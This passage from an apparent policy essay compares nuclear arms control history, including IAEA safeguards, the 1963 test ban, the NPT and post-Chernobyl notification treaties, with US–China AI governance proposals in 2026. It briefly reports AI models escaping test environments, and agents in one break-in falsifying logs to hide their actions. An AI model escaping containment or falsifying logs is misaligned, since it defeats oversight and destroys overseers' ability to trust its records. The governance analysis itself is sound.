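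This is close to the arrangement that the Acheson–Lilienthal group had rejected, in which countries run dangerous plants and outsiders check them. Inspectors can report suspected violations, but they cannot stop a government from using its material. The agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

Safeguards are also much better at tracking declared material than at finding secret material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large undeclared enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only in countries that accept it. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation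 Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep their weapons programmes out of the system.

Summerscales points out that some recipients of nuclear assistance, including India and Pakistan, went on to build bombs. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This body would inspect and test AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the IAEA among the models they discuss most often.

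The proposals differ in how much power they would give an international body. Most would have it set safety standards, check compliance and help countries use AI safely. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed letting only countries with adequate domestic regulation hold powerful AI chips, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" borrows Eisenhower's bargain. Countries that regulate frontier AI at home would share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, return to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of real international control.

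Inspectors would need something to count, and compute is the usual candidate because only a few companies can design or manufacture the best chips. Sastry and colleagues, in another of the works Hatz reviews, argue that this lets governments control hardware in a way they cannot control data or algorithms, which anyone can send over the internet. An agency could keep accounts much as the IAEA does. Manufacturers would report chip sales, owners would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records.

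Counting chips would also reveal less than reading a company's code or examining its models, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that hurt the 1946 talks. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI, thinks the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if verification focuses on hardware and the methods are developed in advance.

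The United States and China have most of the world's compute, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it. But China would see a rule that froze the current American lead much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

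The analogy has drawn more critics as it has spread. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval published in Russian translation, argues that the analogy makes nuclear control look more successful than it was and underestimates the problem of AI. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. If that is right, copying the IAEA's inspections would not be enough for an AI agency, which would also need powerful governments willing to pressure violators.

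Private ownership is the difference that critics raise most often. States built the first bombs, whereas companies build frontier AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* observes that the head of a single AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Private ownership makes control harder but does not rule out inspection. Private utilities own most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them under an agreement with the Japanese government.

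Copying is a more serious problem. Someone who steals plutonium gets only that stock, and its owner can discover the loss, whereas someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) leaves the original in place and can make any number of further copies. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear material offers no parallel. Chip controls can affect who trains a powerful model and who can run it on a large scale, but they can do little about an open-weight model once it is released, so a treaty would have to apply before then.

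Physics sets fairly narrow limits on how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms and chips let developers reach the same AI capability with less hardware each year. A fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering dangerous models. Negotiators could lower it over time, but inspectors would then have to check many more data centres. Compute limits are therefore better suited to slowing the most advanced projects than to permanently preventing anyone from gaining a particular capability.

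AI's wide civilian use makes the difficulty of 1946 harder to resolve. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a policy designed around weapons could neglect its economic value. A high threshold would partly meet this objection by exempting almost all businesses and researchers. But a large data centre can train a new model one month and serve ordinary customers the next with the same chips, so an inspector who has counted the chips correctly still has to find out how the owner is using them. In that respect AI chips resemble an enrichment plant more than a lump of plutonium, and nobody has found a reliable AI equivalent of denatured fuel.

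Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security, which gives it a reason to accept limits. They see no similar point of diminishing returns for AI, so a country in the lead may always want more.

AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments. According to the article in Minval, these incidents are unlikely to sustain the political pressure needed for a lasting inspection system, because they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. But even the bombings of 1945 led only to negotiations, which failed over who would have to make the first concession.

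Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without being a template. It gives strategists concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals such as international ownership easier to discuss. It also helps to learn, before anyone tries a nuclear policy on AI, that it would fail.

Some sceptics would start with more modest measures. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI development is already spread across tens of firms and countries, and that governments should focus on norms of responsible behaviour. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) treats governing AI at home as more urgent than building international frameworks. Neither approach rules out preparing for a treaty. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends starting technical work on verification now, even though a political opening seems unlikely,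 and proposes an exchange between experts in the field. That exchange could begin before either government agrees to a limit.

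## The nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis (1958–1970)

On 25 July 1963, after about ten days of talks in Moscow, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was the first treaty to restrict how these countries developed nuclear weapons. It came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. But the three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed almost the same treaty seven weeks before the crisis began.

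### The dispute over inspections

Radioactive fallout first made testing a public issue. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in US history.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect most tests. Political talks opened there on 31 October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain soon stopped testing while they negotiated.

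Tests in the open air were fairly easy to detect because they released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion produces little detectable beyond a shock wave in the rock, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. American data released in January 1959 showed that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about detecting underground tests. Physicists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

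The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They also thought that a loosely verified treaty would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The Soviet government suspected, as it had in 1946, that inspectors would spy. In May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which made that suspicion harder to dismiss.

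The argument gradually narrowed to how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory.

| | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, only for the Americans to ask for more.

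The two sides were only four inspections apart, but neither figure followed directly from the science. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Kennedy also had to satisfy two thirds of the Senate. The two sides had not settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the site, so agreeing on a number would have left much of the dispute unresolved.

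### Ten days in Moscow

Since 1959 the Western governments had offered to get round the problem by banning only the tests that countries could detect from outside. They drafted a full treaty on this basis in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it because underground tests would continue. Khrushchev accepted the idea in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963.

The negotiators removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin by leaving out underground tests, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty has no inspectors or verification agency. Each side relied on its own aircraft and seismometers, and from October 1963 the United States also used satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in space.

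This left little for the Moscow talks to settle. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions, such as digging canals, and a right to withdraw from the treaty. Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, resisted both. Harriman gave up the exemption and got a clause allowing withdrawal on three months' notice. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* credits the years of earlier discussion with clarifying views and greatly reducing disagreement.

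The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. More than 100 other states soon signed.

The drawback of the compromise was that testing moved underground, where it increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO. Kennedy promised his military chiefs an extensive underground programme to win their support. By the time the superpowers stopped testing in the early 1990s, the United States had carried out 815 of its 1,030 tests underground, and the Soviet Union 496 of its 715.

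The treaty was therefore much better at reducing fallout than at slowing the arms race. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the largest source of fallout was gone, along with much of the public pressure for a complete ban. States did not adopt a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

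### What the missile crisis changed

The crisis changed how Kennedy and Khrushchev dealt with each other more than it changed their positions on inspections. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they began exchanging private letters about a test ban after the crisis. In his December letter, Khrushchev only returned to the Soviet offer of 1960. By the spring of 1963 the talks were stuck again.

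The hotline was the most direct result of the missile crisis. One long letter from Khrushchev had taken nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev had broadcast his final reply on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. It carried typed messages rather than calls, by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. An annex specified the route and the equipment each side would supply. The link opened on 30 August.

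American disarmament proposals had called for rapid communication between governments since April 1962, before the missile crisis. The crisis made the need obvious, and meeting it did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963 helped with the test ban. He announced the Moscow talks, which he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed in April, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev allowed the Soviet press to reprint the speech.

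The crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach some agreement in 1963, and without it Khrushchev might have kept refusing the partial ban. But the partial ban had been proposed before the crisis, and the crisis did not make either side more willing to compromise on underground tests.

### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Another explanation for the treaty is that both superpowers mainly wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. In the June speech, Kennedy called "the further spread of nuclear arms" one of the greatest hazards of 1963. In March he had told reporters that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

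China worried both the American and Soviet governments. The Soviet Union had stopped helping the Chinese bomb programme in 1959, and talks to repair relations between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties were collapsing in Moscow while Harriman was there. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The Soviet Union was also anxious to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, which signed the treaty.

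The terms fit this explanation quite well. Countries that already had the bomb could afford to test underground, while a newcomer's first tests would be harder and more expensive there. China denounced the treaty as a fraud largely for this reason.

The test ban treaty was a weak barrier to new nuclear powers. It did not bind China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, and India later complied with it by testing underground. A complete ban would have hindered new nuclear powers more, but it would also have stopped the superpowers' own tests and required inspections they could not agree on. Fear of other countries' bombs explains well why both superpowers wanted a treaty, and the Soviet split with China helps explain why Khrushchev was ready for one by July 1963. But their choice of a partial ban had more to do with inspections than with that fear.

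### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) directly restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. States negotiated it in a disarmament committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The two countries' main dispute was over American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the plans, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank.

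States without nuclear weapons then bargained over the text. The superpowers' drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for a binding duty to negotiate on it, and Italy was among those that objected to a treaty of unlimited duration. The final text went some way towards meeting them:

- States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards.
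- The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to help others get one.
- All parties have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and those able to help others develop it should do so.
- All parties must negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It was to last 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. A conference could review it every five years.

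The bargain was lopsided because inspectors could check whether a state without nuclear weapons was diverting uranium, but the disarmament clause had no deadline and no inspectors. Smaller states accepted the bargain partly because their neighbours' promises made them safer. A country with no plans to build a bomb also gave up little by promising not to.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including France and China in 1992, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, partly because the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan not to build them.

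### Three failed reviews

The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, after four weeks of talks. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

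The review conferences decide by consensus, and this was the third in a row to fail. Russia had blocked the 2022 text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying, and the United States had blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The Iran war is only part of the explanation. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the rejected document was very modest and would have reaffirmed decisions made at earlier conferences. He finds that states still voice strong support for the treaty, but their follow-through has been weak.

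The failure changed no state's legal duties. States without nuclear weapons are still barred from building them and must still accept inspections. But the failure has damaged the political side of the bargain, because those states have less and less reason to believe that the disarmament promise will bring results.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired three months before that conference. Signed in 2010, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the long-range weapons ready for use. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) notes that it also let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. In 1963, Moscow had refused to allow more than three a year.

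Verification broke down well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to The Republic. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits on warheads. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that President Trump told a reporter this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently sent no reply before the deadline.

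New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty instead of an extension, but no negotiations were under way, according to Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Wolf (2026) reported the following week that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Such a promise can hold for some time, but either government can drop it without notice, and neither can send inspectors to check the other's warheads.

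Trump wants China in any new treaty, but Beijing sees little reason to accept limits now because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives estimates of more than 600 for China and more than 5,000 for each of the other two. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiating a treaty. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

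### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese leaders have discussed human control over military AI at several summits since 2024. Their written statements are much narrower than what American officials have described.

The clearest written commitment concerns nuclear weapons. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made this statement before. The commitment is political and does not require either country to disclose anything about how its nuclear command works.

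At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments published the results of their September meeting in Washington in separate announcements a day apart, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announcements describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents, but neither limits building or using AI. The White House announced that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement still calls it AI.

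Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had already held a first session. This gives it senior leadership and regular meetings, but may also make it easy for a trade dispute to disrupt. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but it was his expectation rather than an agreed agenda.

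Bessent made the broadest claim after the Shenzhen summit in November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That was a proposal by Xi, and it did not mention the military.

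In the interview, Bessent first described the scope as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a person could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

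Trump was even vaguer and gave no details of what either country would have to do. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The 1963 solution would not work for a rule on human control. Governments could detect an atmospheric test from abroad, but no satellite can show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target, so such a rule has the same verification problem as a ban on underground testing. The two governments could still write down what they mean by human involvement and which decisions it covers, as they did for nuclear weapons in 2024. Each side could then at least object when the other's published doctrine or exercises contradicted the promise.

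A shared fear of third parties might give the United States and China a stronger reason to go further, as it did in the 1960s, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both worried about other countries getting nuclear weapons. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could together guard against the malicious use of AI. But much of Washington's worry about AI is about China itself. Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that America's best defence is for its own laboratories to stay ahead.

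## Reporting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl (1986–2015)

On 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, IAEA members adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. One requires a state to warn others when an accident may spread radiation across a border. The other sets out how states can ask each other for help. Neither sets safety standards for reactors. A treaty on reactor safety took eight more years, and an attempt to tighten it after the Fukushima disaster failed.

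### From the explosion to the treaties

The reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but did not warn other governments. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own, then worked out from the wind and the mix of isotopes that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences.

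No multilateral treaty had required Moscow to report the accident to other countries. On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for such a treaty, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international early-warning system. Within three weeks of the accident, both blocs wanted an agreement.

The IAEA's board ordered drafts of a notification treaty and an assistance treaty on 21 May 1986. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of all the agency's members then adopted them. About 60 states had signed by the time the IAEA reported to the United Nations that autumn. The notification treaty entered into force on 27 October and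 the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987.

### What the conventions require

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. Each party must keep a contact point open at all times. Governments must report accidents at privately owned plants as well as at their own.

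The hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. India, France, Iran and others wanted the treaty to cover every accident that could spread radiation abroad, including accidents involving these weapons. Until the day before the talks ended, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. India's delegate replied that the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report if such accidents were as unlikely as they claimed.

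Under the compromise, states "may" report accidents that the treaty does not cover. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China indicated at the meeting that they would. The binding duty does cover military reactors, because it applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located".

Italy and Switzerland objected to the threshold. Italy's delegate complained that the state where the accident happened would judge for itself whether the release would cross a border and whether it would matter there. Switzerland wanted a state to notify others whenever it took measures to protect its own people from radiation. Under that rule, Moscow would have had to warn its neighbours when it evacuated Pripyat on 27 April, a day before the Swedish alarm. The Swiss delegate also expected governments to disagree about what "radiological safety significance" meant, because European countries had just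 interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways.

In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. Even if one of its plants was the source, Russia might not have had to notify anyone under the threshold, because the levels in the rest of Europe were too low to threaten health.

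The drafters also dropped an article that would have required affected countries to send the IAEA their own radiation measurements. Argentina's delegate called it vital for tracking how a release spreads. The omission is odd because Swedish measurements had first exposed the Chernobyl accident.

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires less. A state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any and on what terms, but it may refuse or charge for its assistance. The state receiving help must give foreign teams legal immunity and deal with claims for damage they cause, unless it opted out of these provisions when it joined. Argentina objected that a country already suffering from an accident would also have to pay for its helpers' mistakes.

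Neither convention has penalties. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a party may opt out of both.

### Why drafting took four weeks

The drafters started from guidelines that the IAEA had already published. In May 1984, experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had met to work out when a state should warn its neighbours. The resulting *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (IAEA, 1985) define a reportable event in almost the same words as the treaty, recommend round-the-clock contact points, and list much of the information that the treaty later required. Another set of guidelines, published in January 1984, covered emergency assistance.

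Before Chernobyl, governments had shown little interest in turning model texts on emergency assistance into a general treaty. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) recounts that the agency's members asked in 1964 for help in arranging emergency assistance agreements, and that governments received model texts in 1967. By 1986 the only such agreement between the agency and its members was a Nordic one from 1963, although several European neighbours had made bilateral deals. Yet in a 1982 survey cited by the GAO (1985), the US Congress's audit office, 44 of 56 countries replied that they might need outside help in a major radiation accident. Chernobyl gave governments the political reason to act on work that their experts had largely finished.

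The IAEA also gave states a place to negotiate, so they did not have to spend months setting up a forum. Both Cold War blocs belonged to it, and it had a board that could order a draft, staff who knew the subject and a conference that could adopt the result.

Most importantly, the treaties required little of states. They did not have to change their reactors or admit inspectors, and they only had to warn others once an accident had happened. Governments that wanted more nuclear power also needed to reassure voters. Italy's delegate said it would be difficult and inadvisable to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and Indonesia's delegate hoped the conventions would restore confidence in it.

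The drafters kept out even modest extra duties. Iran proposed that neighbouring states should *consider* planning for emergencies together, which the 1985 guidelines already recommended. Iran withdrew the proposal after the United States objected.

They also made the treaties easy to join. Each needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signature alone. This explains how the notification treaty took effect a month after it was adopted, while the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacked enough ratifications to do so more than two years after its adoption.

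### Safety rules without penalties

Soon after Chernobyl, some governments wanted to go further. The IAEA's *Draft resolution submitted by Austria* (1986) urged states to examine binding safety standards for new and existing plants, with a draft ready for the agency's next annual conference. Austria, which had built a nuclear power station but voted in a referendum not to open it, wanted IAEA staff to check compliance. No binding standards followed in 1987.

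States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. It covers civilian nuclear power stations on land. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction". The parties must have safety laws, license their plants and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. But the convention mostly sets general aims and leaves the technical standards to each country.

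Governments check each other's compliance through peer review. Every three years each party writes a report on its nuclear safety, other parties read it and send questions, and they all discuss the reports at a meeting in Vienna. They can criticise a country and ask it to report on its progress at the next meeting, but they cannot inspect its plants, fine it or close a reactor.

Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima disaster. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and knocked out the cooling of three reactors, which melted down. The wave was more than twice as high as the plant's operator had prepared for. Japan had joined the convention and taken part in its reviews, yet its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Other governments had been able to question this arrangement for years, but only Japan could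 change it, which it did after the accident.

### The failed amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a change to the convention's article on the design and construction of plants. Countries would have had to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination outside the site. The same aims would have applied to existing plants, so a country might have had to refit reactors that were decades old.

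The parties agreed in April 2014 to hold a conference on the proposed amendment, and the conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Under the rules, two-thirds of all parties, or 52 of the 77, could have adopted it, but nobody forced a vote.

A senior American official opposed the amendment, arguing that ratifying one would distract countries from taking full part in the existing system, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Other critics pointed out that American companies had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima. Some diplomats feared that stricter rules would put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

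Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some governments would have found it very hard to get the amendment ratified at home. In the United States, for example, the original convention went to the Senate in May 1995 and was not ratified until 1999. Wanner added that many countries feared "massive cost increases" from refitting older plants.

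Cost probably mattered more than the worry about participation. The amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so a reluctant government could have declined to ratify and kept its existing duties. But it would have had to explain to its own voters why its old reactors did not need to meet the new standard.

The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It applies the Swiss aims to new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is a political commitment that does not change the treaty, but the parties agreed to discuss it in their peer reviews.

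Wanner gave two different assessments of the result. In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by ENSI, the agency he headed, he called it "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". Bloomberg quotes him as saying that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The second assessment is closer to the legal position. Fukushima had created a lot of political pressure, but the Swiss amendment would have cost the largest nuclear countries money, which the 1986 treaties had not.

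### A channel for AI incidents

The US–China channel for AI incidents has a similar purpose to the notification treaty, but the governments have published very little about it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The two governments announced days later that they had agreed on a channel.

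The memorandum on the 1963 hotline specified the cable route and the equipment. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) notes that the September announcement did not even identify the institutions that would run the new channel. In November, Bessent described it as a direct line through which each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

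Others want firmer reporting duties, but their proposals are not yet binding. Gong Ke has proposed a list of incidents that each side must report, which would bring the channel closer to the 1986 treaty. Britain's planned Manchester Compact would ask developers to report incidents quickly.

The US and China would first have to agree on what an incident is. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports, but some would come too late to prevent the damage.

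The Swiss proposal of 1986 suggests a better rule. It could require each government to notify the other once a company had shut down an AI model, cut off its internet access or taken other emergency measures because an AI system had acted outside the company's control. Nobody would have to prove harm abroad first. But a company could avoid a report by not taking such measures.

AI incidents would also be harder to detect than Chernobyl was. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden without any admission from Moscow, and its isotopes indicated that it came from a reactor. The victim of a computer intrusion may know only that an unknown attacker broke in. The best evidence is often in the AI developer's logs, but in one of the 2026 break-ins OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, its developer may have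 no logs.

Confusion about who is responsible is a strong argument for a communication channel between governments. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick message could help, though the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

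A government can notify other countries of an accident only if it knows what has happened. The nuclear guidelines assumed that each plant had an emergency plan telling its operator when to alert the authorities. Triolo argues that Washington and Beijing would likewise need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically before the two governments could notify each other.

Some such rules exist, but they were not designed for urgent warnings between countries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to EU regulators. California's 2025 law on frontier AI generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control over a model as critical if someone is killed or injured as a result,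 so an agent that breaks into a foreign database without hurting anyone might not qualify.

Companies and governments would also have reasons to withhold information. A useful report might have to describe a security flaw before anyone had fixed it, or reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The 1986 treaty lets a state supply details in confidence and doesn't require it to reveal technical secrets beyond what other countries need to protect their people. An AI treaty could start by requiring a similarly short list of details, including the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the model is still active and how to stop it. It would probably leave out military AI, as the 1986 treaty left out nuclear weapons.

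## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals (1974–2016)

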